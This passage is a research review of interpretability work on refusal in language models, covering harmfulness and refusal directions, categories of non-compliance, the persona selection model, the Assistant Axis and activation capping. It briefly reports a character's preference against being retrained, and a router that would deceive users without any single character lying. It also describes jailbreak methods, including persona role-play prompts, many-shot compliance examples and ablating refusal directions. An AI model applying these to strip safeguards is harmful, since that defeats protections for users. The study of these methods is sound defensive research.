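Activations group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model is about to refuse after the template. The difference in means at the earlier position gives a *harmfulness direction*, which has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama 2.

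Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so an ordinary steering experiment can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore used a test in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to opposite answers. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the answer without steering was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

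The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive because the direction made the model produce a word that normally begins a compliant reply. The result for the refusal direction is more ambiguous. "No" is the right answer about the cake, but it is also a refusal word, so a direction that merely promotes refusal words would leave the answer unchanged. Such a direction would also explain why, in the slides by Zhao and colleagues, adding the refusal direction to the bomb example changes "Certainly" to "No". The test shows that the two directions do different things, but not that the model's assessment of harm stayed the same when the refusal direction was added.

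Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mostly carries a shallow signal to refuse. When Arditi and colleagues added their direction to Gemma, the model produced a warning about the dangers of yoga. This result fits that conclusion less well, unless a model that has started to refuse then generates a reason to fit the refusal.

There is also some doubt about what the harmfulness direction measures. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the request's last token explained the readings along this direction in 71 of 75 training runs. A forum post, *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, also questions the usual interpretation of the refusal direction, using 100 requests and nine models. Some of these models had no instruction training, and the smallest was DistilGPT-2, so a pattern common to all nine can hardly be specific to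 learned refusal.

### Treating a request as harmful and still complying

If the two stages are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In that case, its activation at the end of the request resembles those for harmful requests, but its activation after the template resembles those for accepted ones. Zhao and colleagues call these measurements the model's "beliefs", but they are distances to groups of activations and don't imply that the model weighed the harm and chose to ignore it.

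Several kinds of jailbreak lowered the refusal reading, and for some of them the harmfulness reading stayed high. In those cases the model still represented the request as harmful but didn't refuse it. A jailbreak that successfully disguised the request would lower both readings. However, a high harmfulness reading could come from alarming words left in the prompt, whether or not those words would ordinarily have made the model refuse.

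The harmfulness reading is useful in either case. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes Latent Guard, a detector that classifies requests by their activations before the refusal stage. On prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The harmfulness reading also still worked after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that detecting harm leads more reliably to refusal.

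Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of risk than refusal directions do. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for particular harms fed into general ones. Zhao and colleagues' finding is also compatible with the original single-direction claim.

### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

A model may refuse a request for reasons other than harm. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of requests in three models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some categories concerned safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others covered requests that a model can't fulfil because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a human with a body and a past. One category came from a benchmark of harmless requests that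 sound dangerous.

For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 requests that call for non-compliance and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and over-refusal were almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosine similarities of about 0.96 or more.

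The directions also form two groups. Averaging the published figures gives an average cosine similarity of 0.71 among the seven safety and content-policy categories, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the groups. So the directions for harm-based refusals are fairly similar, as Zhao and colleagues also found. Much of the diversity comes from the other reasons for not complying.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction in turn while the model answered 200 requests, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the highest strength, all 11 directions had nearly the same effect on Gemma, which refused 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the harmless ones. The researchers compare this to a single control knob. The other models had exceptions, such as Qwen's direction for incomplete requests, which left both refusal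 rates at about half.

When a model refuses almost everything, though, any two directions will look alike. At a lower strength, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. The safety directions took effect at lower strengths than the others.

One would expect this from a single refusal signal. If a direction has a cosine of 0.4 to the signal, only 40% of its length lies along the signal, so it has to be two and a half times as strong to have the same effect as the signal's own direction. At high enough strength, every direction that overlaps with the signal makes the model refuse, so a model with one signal can have a cone of refusal directions.

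In Gemma, the part of each direction that doesn't overlap still affected the wording of refusals. With the direction for humanising requests added, Gemma always explained its refusals by saying it was an AI, even when the request was harmful. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests added instead, 76% of its replies treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama. With the humanising direction added, its most common reason for refusing was safety, at 48%.

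Differences in topic don't seem to be the main cause. Joad and colleagues rewrote safety requests as requests on the same subject that the model lacked the ability to fulfil, and computed a new direction. Adding this direction raised the number of refusals that mentioned the model's abilities from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of six such rewrites changed the stated reason as intended, and two had no clear effect.

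### What removal and sparse features add

Removing the category directions gave much less uniform results. The researchers took requests of all 11 kinds that a model had refused and counted how many it stopped refusing after each removal. In Gemma, removing the crime direction had the largest effect, but it stopped only 14% of the refusals. Removing most of the others stopped fewer than 5%.

One refusal signal could produce this result as well. If the signal lies along one direction, then removing another direction whose cosine with it is $c$ leaves a fraction of the signal equal to

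$$1 - c^2$$

If a vector has a cosine of 0.4 with the model's refusal signal, removing it leaves 84% of the signal's squared length. The same vector can therefore cause refusal when enough of it is added but have very little effect when removed.

But separate signals would produce the same results in these experiments if each could cause a refusal on its own, as in one of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits. The two explanations differ on whether removing some single direction would stop every kind of refusal.

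The most effective direction Joad and colleagues found for Gemma stopped 97% of refusals in the safety and content-policy categories but only 41% in the others. The figures for Qwen were 97% and 81%. So a single direction accounts for nearly all refusals based on harm in these two models. The other refusals partly depend on it, and at least in Gemma they seem to depend on something else too.

These figures are for the best directions found. Gemma's come from the best of five runs with a filtered mixture of the categories, and Qwen's come from the over-refusal category alone. The paper is also inconsistent about that Qwen direction, which stops 92% of all refusals according to the appendix but only about 74% according to the main text. Directions from a plain mixture of the categories stopped an average of 35% of all refusals in Qwen and 46% in Gemma. Both models have a direction that removes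 most refusals, but averaging over varied examples doesn't reliably find it.

Removing a refusal direction can also fail because of redundancy across layers. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on "hydra" features, which stay inactive unless someone suppresses earlier refusal features. Removing a direction at every layer, as Arditi and colleagues did, doesn't stop a backup that uses a different direction. A refusal that survives an edit might therefore come from a mechanism that is normally inactive.

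To see what the 11 directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations into features, like the one Anthropic trained for Haiku. Each autoencoder for Gemma had 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused requests from benign ones. In the middle layer they examined, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. The researchers call the shared features a reusable core, and a longer tail of features is specific to particular topics or styles, such as legal disclaimers.

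The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that 893 features appear on all 11 lists in that layer, which is impossible if two of the lists share only 767. Ten of the categories also used the same pool of benign requests for comparison, which alone would make their lists more alike.

A causal test supports the idea more strongly. Adding a combination of just ten refusal features reproduced the general increase in refusals, while random sets of features had much weaker effects. The core features also don't seem to represent harm itself. A language model that labeled them from examples described one as harmful public messaging when the examples were hate speech, but as a request for an unsupported medium when they were requests beyond a model's abilities.

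### "I don't know" and "I won't"

The categories that Joad and colleagues compared differ in wording and length as well as in the reason for refusing. To control for this, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts in matched sets of four for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a made-up novel, which nobody could know, or of a woman who lives in the user's building. Giving out her number would invade her privacy. The harmless counterparts, in nearly the same words, are requests for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office, respectively.

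The researchers kept only the 213 sets in which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered their counterparts. Three of the models were standard versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The other three were copies that the researchers had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

Subtracting each harmless prompt's activation from its counterpart's gave one direction for not knowing and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, well above the 0.42 average between the two groups in Joad and colleagues' data. Differences between the prompts may therefore have made refusals look more varied than they are. But matching can also create similarity. In the phone-number example, both harmless versions replace a person with an institution, and that change would appear in both directions even if it had nothing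 to do with refusal.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a part specific to one kind of refusal. They report that the common part has 92–95% of the direction's length. This isn't additional evidence, because for two unit vectors with cosine $c$ the common part always has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

which is 0.92 for a cosine of 0.70 and 0.95 for 0.79.

In a more informative test, the researchers trained classifiers on one kind of refusal and tried them on the other. Classifiers trained to separate unsafe prompts from their harmless counterparts were 80–86% accurate on the "I don't know" prompts. In the opposite direction, accuracy was only 58–63%, where guessing would give 50%. The gap also appeared in two newer models, in a second dataset, and when the researchers reversed the order of the refusal training.

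Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. But the "I don't know" prompts may also contain an easier clue, because they mention invented people and things. Classifiers trained on them were about 95% accurate on prompts of the same kind, but a classifier that had learned to spot unfamiliar names would be little help with a prompt about a real neighbour's phone number. The asymmetry would then reflect how the classifiers learned the task, and not necessarily how the model refuses.

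The two kinds of refusal separated most clearly in the final layers. The shared direction there promoted words such as "sorry" and suppressed "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues call this "commit-then-specify" because the model seems to commit to refusing first and specify the reason later. They didn't adjust their measurements for the length of the activations, which usually grows from layer to layer, so part of the late separation may come from that growth.

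Adding either direction generally made the further-trained models refuse more harmless prompts, strongly in Llama and only slightly in Gemma. The specific parts shifted the reason given for refusing towards uncertainty or safety. The study didn't test whether removing the shared direction stops both kinds of refusal. The Gemma result from Joad and colleagues, in which most refusals unrelated to harm remained, is better evidence on this question.

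### One control, several reasons

Most of these findings fit an account in which one shared signal controls whether a model refuses, and several other components control why and how. Different features respond to different problems with a request and feed into the shared signal. Any direction that overlaps with this signal can cause a refusal, and the part that doesn't overlap influences the explanation. This accounts for the cones, the similar effects of adding the 11 directions, and the common component that Son and colleagues found. It is also consistent with most of the original claim about harmful requests.

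The order of these steps is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that the model registers harm before it forms a refusal, while Son and colleagues find that the specific grounds for refusing come last. Both could be right, because Son and colleagues measured only the final token of the prompt. The model has read the whole request by then, and its late layers may be retrieving a reason it identified earlier in order to put it into words. Neither study traced the same information from one stage to the other.

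The idea of a single control also fails for refusals unrelated to harm, at least in Gemma. It may fail for harmful requests too, where Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions could be separate controls. If they are, they should matter for different requests, and one experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests that they do. The researchers removed several directions in the cone, one at a time, and kept the most successful result for each request. For comparison, they removed a single direction and randomly sampled the same number of replies. Varying the direction produced more harmful answers with few attempts, but with more attempts, chance variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

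## The case that refusal belongs to the Assistant character

Nearly all the experiments so far tested the Assistant, so they do not rule out the view that refusal belongs to that character alone. The case for this view starts from the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026. They do not claim to have originated the idea, which several earlier writers had proposed in other forms. The best evidence for it comes from measurements of how models represent the roles they play.

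### One character among many

A story might have Linda ask her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Marks and colleagues argue that this is how pre-training teaches a model to play many characters. If the text is a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", the model writes the Assistant's lines as it would write any other character's.

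On this theory, post-training refines the Assistant but leaves it a simulated character. In Marks and colleagues' formal statement, pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over characters, with competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each training example then acts as evidence. If $h$ is one hypothesis and the example pairs an input $x$ with a reply $y$, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

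$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose a model starts with even odds between a cautious Assistant who refuses to help build a bomb 95% of the time and an obliging one who refuses 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one training example of such a refusal moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of the cautious Assistant. Real training follows this rule only loosely, and Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict equivalence.

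The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. One known attack fills a long prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests. Under the theory, this works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

Some evidence for the theory comes from training that had unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into the code it wrote, it also began to express a desire to harm humans. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. This makes sense if the model is learning about a character, because someone who adds flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request may just be following instructions. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controlled this kind of change also responded to quotations from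 morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

A commenter on the forum copy of Marks and colleagues' post objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory would also have fit a model that stayed benign. One of the authors replied that the flaws in the training data looked egregious, and that the relevant comparison is with the same model before the training, which accounts for how rare malice is. The commenter conceded that another case was harder to dismiss: training on archaic bird names led a model to say that the United States has 38 states. The author's argument is more convincing for these results, but a prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence, and refusal in role-play is a good subject for one.

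### From character to refusal

Marks and colleagues do treat refusal as a trait. They write that Claude, meaning the character, has a preference against answering harmful queries, and that other preferences follow from it, such as not wanting to be retrained to comply. They don't say that refusal should weaken when the model plays someone else. That is an inference from their theory, and it has four steps:

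1. After pre-training, a model can simulate characters who would refuse to explain how to make a poison and characters who would gladly explain it.
2. Post-training shows the Assistant refusing. These examples are evidence about the Assistant and say little about how a poisoner behaves.
3. A prompt that assigns the role of a poisoner changes what the model has to predict, from the Assistant's reply to the poisoner's.
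4. The model relies on what it learned about poisoners in pre-training, so it answers.

By the same reasoning, a model playing a conscientious nurse should still refuse, and in the nurse's own words.

The second step is the weakest because training on the Assistant's replies could also change other characters. Marks and colleagues call this "persona leakage" and offer it as one explanation of why Claude avoids some harmful content even outside the Assistant's turn. If enough of the Assistant's caution spreads to other characters, refusal could be model-wide even if the persona selection model is correct.

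Refusal is also a difficult case for the theory that post-training mainly selects from what the model already has. Marks and colleagues note that a small share of features, under 1% in one study, exist only in post-trained models, and that these often relate to refusal. Anthropic's results for Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest the same. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the new features extend the Assistant's character or are a separate mechanism that training built from scratch.

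*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) provides more direct support. It describes training models on personality statements like those in psychological questionnaires. The training data contained no harmful requests, yet the models became safer. The instructions allowed the model to decline a statement and included a refusal phrase, which could have taught refusal directly, but a test of that clause showed that the improvement didn't depend on it. One would expect this result if refusal follows from broader traits. However, the training was adversarial, so part of the improvement may come from making the models more robust in general.

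### A map of the characters

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among the others in the model's activations. Lu and colleagues looked for that place in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another language model to help write 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, including one about people who take credit for others' work. Each role had five system prompts, so asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 responses per role.

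A language model graded how fully each response took on the role, and the researchers discarded responses that didn't take it on at all. They averaged the residual stream, usually at the middle layer, over every token of the remaining responses to get *role vectors*. Full and partial performances of a role had separate vectors, so each model had between 377 and 463.

Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component had fantastical or bohemian characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and roles like evaluator and consultant at the other. Each model has its own activation space, so directions from different models can't be compared by cosine similarity. The researchers instead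 compared the roles' positions along each component. For the first component, the correlation between every pair of models was above 0.92. Later components agreed less, and Gemma's third was almost uncorrelated with the other two models'.

The default Assistant was 3% of the way in from one edge of the first component, compared with 27% to 50% on the other leading components. The Assistant Axis, which is the difference in means between the default Assistant and the fully played roles, had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. The main way characters differ in these models is therefore roughly how much each one resembles the Assistant.

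Unlike the refusal direction, the axis comes from the tokens of the reply, so it partly reflects how the text already sounds. The questions used to build the axis did not request harmful help, and the grading removed role-play responses in which the model refused. Any effect of the axis on harmful requests is therefore not simply a result of building it from refusals.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis exists before post-training. They ran the chat model's responses through the pre-trained version of Gemma and found nearly identical components. When they added the chat models' axis to the pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, the models' completions of phrases such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the Assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned in pre-training, though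 this doesn't show that refusal came from them too.

The Assistant is also less distinct in some languages than in others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) builds a second Assistant vector by contrasting the Assistant with five other roles. This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the published axis, but the five roles came from the far end of that axis, which favours agreement. The vector's length falls from 17.5 in high-resource languages to 8.9 in low-resource ones. A weaker Assistant might help explain why models refuse less in low-resource languages, alongside the poor separation that Wang and colleagues found.

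### Moving a model along the axis

To test whether the axis affects safety, Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign a character likely to go along with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a character and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Between 0.5% and 4.5% of the models' responses were harmful when they received only the question, compared with between 65.3% and 88.5% when the character was added. A language model graded the responses and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

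This is a very large effect, and steering towards the Assistant reduced it significantly. But refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still answered the question but gave harmless content. In one example, Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It recommended vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators with steering. The axis therefore affects how harmful an answer is, but this experiment gives little evidence that it controls refusal.

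Steering away from the Assistant made harmful responses only slightly more common. On the per-character view, one might expect a bigger change, but most responses to these prompts were already harmful before steering. Harmful questions with no character attached would be a better test, because the models refuse nearly all of them without steering.

Constant steering pushes every activation, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which changes an activation only if it has moved too far from the Assistant:

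$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v} \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. If $\tau$ is 2, a projection of 0.5 rises to 2, and a projection of 3 stays the same.

They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings after trying many, so these results may somewhat overstate the benefit.

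If 65–89% of responses were harmful at first, a 60% cut would still leave about 26–35% harmful, many times the rate without a persona prompt. Returning the model to its usual range on the axis therefore restores only part of the Assistant's safety. The axis may capture the Assistant incompletely, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, or the persona prompts may weaken safety in a way the axis doesn't capture.

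In one conversation, the Assistant returned without any editing. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection on the axis dropped. The user then asked ordinary how-to questions, and the projection rose back into the Assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. Refusal returned along with the Assistant, as the per-character view predicts. Another possible explanation is that the instruction to play a broker, by then several turns old, had lost its influence.

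### Distance from the Assistant and the character's morals

Moving away from the Assistant could weaken refusal in itself, or it could matter only because some of the other characters are harmful. Lu and colleagues have relevant evidence from two-turn conversations in which the model first took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question, then received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15–27% of the variation in harmful responses (the squared correlations).

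Much of the rest presumably depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful responses. Responses near the Assistant's end rarely led to harm. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant makes it possible, but not certain, that a model will take on harmful traits.

The angel is a problem for the simplest version of the per-character view, in which only the Assistant has learned to refuse. If another character far from the Assistant is also safer than a demon, either it has its own tendency to avoid harm or it can use the same mechanism as the Assistant. The harmfulness grades don't show which is true, or whether the angel refused in character or just gave a harmless answer.

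A persona can also make a model refuse more than usual. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for JailbreakBench attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. Without the persona, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to play "ChadGPT", a chatbot without restrictions. With it, the model declined and said that the role-play would go against its principles. The reply mixes a standard apology with the monitor's stated purpose, so it's hard to say which character is refusing.

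*Persistent Personas* found that models with an assigned persona complied with more harmful requests than usual, but also refused more harmless ones, especially questions about public figures or fictional people. If a persona only weakened refusal, the models should have refused fewer requests of both kinds. Over long conversations, they refused more of the harmful requests and behaved more like they did without a persona, a shift similar to Qwen's in the insider-trading conversation.

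### Why a persona effect doesn't locate refusal

The character could determine whether the model refuses, while the refusal mechanism is part of the model and shared by every character. This gated hypothesis predicts the large effect of persona prompts just as well as the per-character hypothesis does, and it explains the angel and the Safety Monitor more easily.

To decide between the two mechanisms, researchers would need to find the refusal direction under another persona and edit it there. Lu and colleagues edited a different direction, the Assistant Axis, which *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found to be nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in the two models it measured. Their results show that persona influences safety, but not which mechanism carries that influence.

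The axis edit may also change more than the persona. Steering towards the Assistant could make the model follow the system prompt less closely. Since the system prompt contains the jailbreak, this would make the model safer even if its character had nothing to do with refusal. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen still accepted the role of information broker with capping in place and then refused or suggested ethical alternatives. But edits to single traits can have unintended effects on safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tests activation edits along directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, and concludes that these directions may be partly entangled with refusal. The side effects mostly improved safety, but the sycophancy results for Llama were an exception, and each result came from a single run.

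Persona prompts have a similar problem, because they change other things besides the persona. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same personas in two ways. Attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when a system prompt described the persona, and 5.9% of the time when example dialogues conveyed it. When the example dialogues expressed no personality, the success rate fell to 2.8%, slightly below the 3.3% for the model with no persona at all, so the examples themselves made the model a little safer.

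In the control, neutral dialogues filled the slots for all 25 personas, but the slot for an unconscientious character still had the most successful attacks, at 9.1%. The paper attributes this to traces of personality in even the neutral examples. The slots may instead have differed in some way unrelated to persona, and that difference would then also explain part of the ranking of "dangerous" personas.

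### Training an identity as a safeguard

Some developers already act on the idea that the Assistant's identity protects safety. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model with downloadable weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the principles that the model should follow. Safety and the model's core identity as an AI assistant rank highest, as "invariants" that no system prompt, developer or user may override. Accuracy and instruction following come next, followed by helpfulness.

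Reflection gives two reasons for the second invariant: post-training selects an assistant persona from the many that a model learns in pre-training, and departures from that persona predict misaligned behaviour. These are the main claims of Marks and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues, and Reflection turns them into a training target.

The training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, Beam learned from handwritten and synthetic examples about its identity, half with its default system prompt and half with a generic one. In reinforcement learning, it answered ordinary questions about what it was and resisted attempts to change its identity. A language model scored the answers. Identity examples made up only 0.48% of the fine-tuning demonstrations that Reflection used to teach values and conversation, and 0.01% of the tokens. Safety examples made up 1.62% of the demonstrations and 0.18%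 of the tokens.

Reflection trained Beam to refuse separately from its identity training, using dedicated examples and reinforcement learning. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but that figure reflects both kinds of training, so we can't tell from it how much the identity training contributed. To find out, one would need to test persona prompts on a version of Beam that had the safety training but not the identity training.

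*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) applies this idea more directly, using supervised fine-tuning to build a safety-minded role into the model's weights. The rationale is that if role-play can make a model unsafe, it can also make it safe. In earlier work, prompting a model to be a good character had given only limited protection.

An identity has to last through long sessions to be useful as a safeguard. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and drifted in conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, but their conversations had at most 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers much longer coding sessions and 23 models from 10 organisations, and reports substantial drift in some of them. The drift appeared mainly in the models' tone and how they described themselves, and a single reminder largely reversed it. Changes of tone don't necessarily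 make a model less safe, so these results are stronger evidence of unstable identity than of weakened refusal.

A stronger assistant identity could also make a model worse at role-play. The model may break character more often, which is a failure when it is playing a game villain who is supposed to stay menacing.

### The model or its mask

Even if training gives the Assistant a perfect character, the underlying network may not be aligned. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, in which the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. Refusal would then be part of the role, and the network could drop it. At the other extreme, the network has no goals and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. Aligning the character would then be most of what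 developers need to do.

Even if the operating-system view is right, refusal might not belong to the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues allow that post-training might add simple machinery outside any persona, such as a filter that blocks sexual content whichever character is speaking. Refusal of harmful requests could be a similar filter, in which case it would be model-wide even though every goal the system pursues belongs to a character.

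The "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks, falls between the extremes. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who knows about the games and lies. Or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. That character honestly wouldn't know about the games, so the system would deceive the user even though no character was lying.

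Marks and colleagues don't apply the router to refusal, but the idea is easy to extend. If a model playing a poisoner received a harmful request, the router might detect it and switch back to the Assistant, who would apologise and decline. Refusal would belong only to the Assistant but would still work in every role, as long as the router detected the harmful request. From the outside, the model would appear to drop its role to refuse.

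Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure how much it leaves out and whether it will still hold as post-training grows. One commenter on their post expects heavy reinforcement learning to erode the distinction between the Assistant and the model itself. In such a system, it would make little sense to ask whether the Assistant or the model refuses. The models that Lu and colleagues studied had no reasoning training or, in Qwen's case, ran with reasoning switched off, so they may be unusually favourable cases for the theory.

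## The case that safety reaches beyond the Assistant character

If refusal belongs to the Assistant, it should disappear from text that the Assistant isn't writing. Researchers can test this without role-play by having a chat model continue a user's half-finished message or a non-conversational document. Post-training normally adjusts the model only on the Assistant's words, so on the per-character view the model should write everything else much as it did before. It mostly does, but Marks and colleagues, whose theory is the starting point for the per-character view, also report two results that don't fit that view well.

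### A coin flip in the user's turn

In the first experiment, the user writes that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model should do, and the text breaks off just before the user gives the result. The model then predicts the user's next word. In Marks and colleagues' example, heads means calculating the odds of a dice roll and tails means planning the poisoning of a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Nothing in the prompt makes heads more likely, so a neutral predictor would give the two words about equal odds.

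The coin-flip experiment had 50 versions. It paired each of five tasks that Claude tends to choose with each of five that it tends to avoid, and swapped which task went with heads. Throughout these versions, Claude favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task. The base model, which had only pre-training, typically stayed near 50%.

This was one proprietary model. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families, using 400 prompts that also varied which task came first. If $p_s$ is the probability of the word that leads to the harmless task and $p_h$ the probability of the other word, the bias is the average over all prompts of

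$$\frac{p_s - p_h}{p_s + p_h}$$

A model that gives both outcomes equal probability scores 0, and one certain of the harmless outcome scores 1. Base models scored near 0, with one mild exception. Among the chat models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.08, but Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.66, meaning it gave the harmless outcome about 83% of the probability. Larger models in a family were generally more biased. Gemma 3 4B slightly favored the harmful outcome, and Nguyen has no explanation for that.

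The bias also correlates with the Assistant's own preferences. Nguyen asked six of the chat models, now speaking as the Assistant, which task in each pair they would rather do. They always picked the harmless one, but with varying confidence, and the coin tended to be more biased for pairs where they were more confident (a pooled correlation of 0.46).

Nguyen also traced when the bias appears, using the saved copies of the OLMo 3 models from each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it was absent after supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during *direct preference optimisation*, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. A related model trained for long reasoning went through the same stages and never developed the bias. It learned from pairs ranked by the quality of their reasoning, while the Instruct model learned from ranked chat replies. This suggests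 the bias comes from training on how an assistant should behave, although the comparison involves only two models.

Further training of the Assistant can reverse the bias. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had trained to give bad medical, financial or sports advice in reply to ordinary user requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the financial version scored −0.17 and the sports version −0.14, so both were now biased towards the harmful outcome. In the Qwen models, the bias towards the harmless outcome shrank but did not reverse. These shifts are hard to explain as something the models learned about users, since the users in the training data had asked for nothing unusual. Safety training contains many users with harmful requests, which ought to make the harmful outcome seem more likely.

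These results are good evidence that the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turns. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because when the coin lands the model has not yet received a request it could refuse. A preference for harmless tasks could influence the user's turn even if refusal were limited to the Assistant.

The results also don't show that the refusal direction causes the bias. Nguyen decoded the activations at each layer into word probabilities and found that the bias emerged from about the middle of Llama 8B and in roughly the last quarter of the Qwen models. This method can detect a preference only once it affects the choice between "heads" and "tails", so an earlier signal could still be the cause. Removing the refusal direction and flipping the coin again would test this directly, but neither study reports doing so.

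### A dangerous document with no dialogue

The second result is closer to refusal. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document presented as instructions for making anthrax, with a title and the start of a numbered list but no user or Assistant. Claude immediately changed the subject every time instead of continuing the instructions. Marks and colleagues say that post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain kinds of extremely harmful content, even outside the Assistant's turn.

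This is a short report about one document, and it omits the number of attempts and the base model's continuation. The comparison with the base model matters because caution in a plain document can come from pre-training rather than from training the Assistant. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding regular reflections on safety to pre-training. On the JB-Completions test, attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time against models trained with two versions of this method.

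Changing the subject also differs from the refusals in earlier experiments. The model did not apologise or mention being an AI, so a search for stock refusal phrases would have missed it. The refusal direction might cause both behaviours, or the model might have learned to avoid some topics through a separate mechanism.

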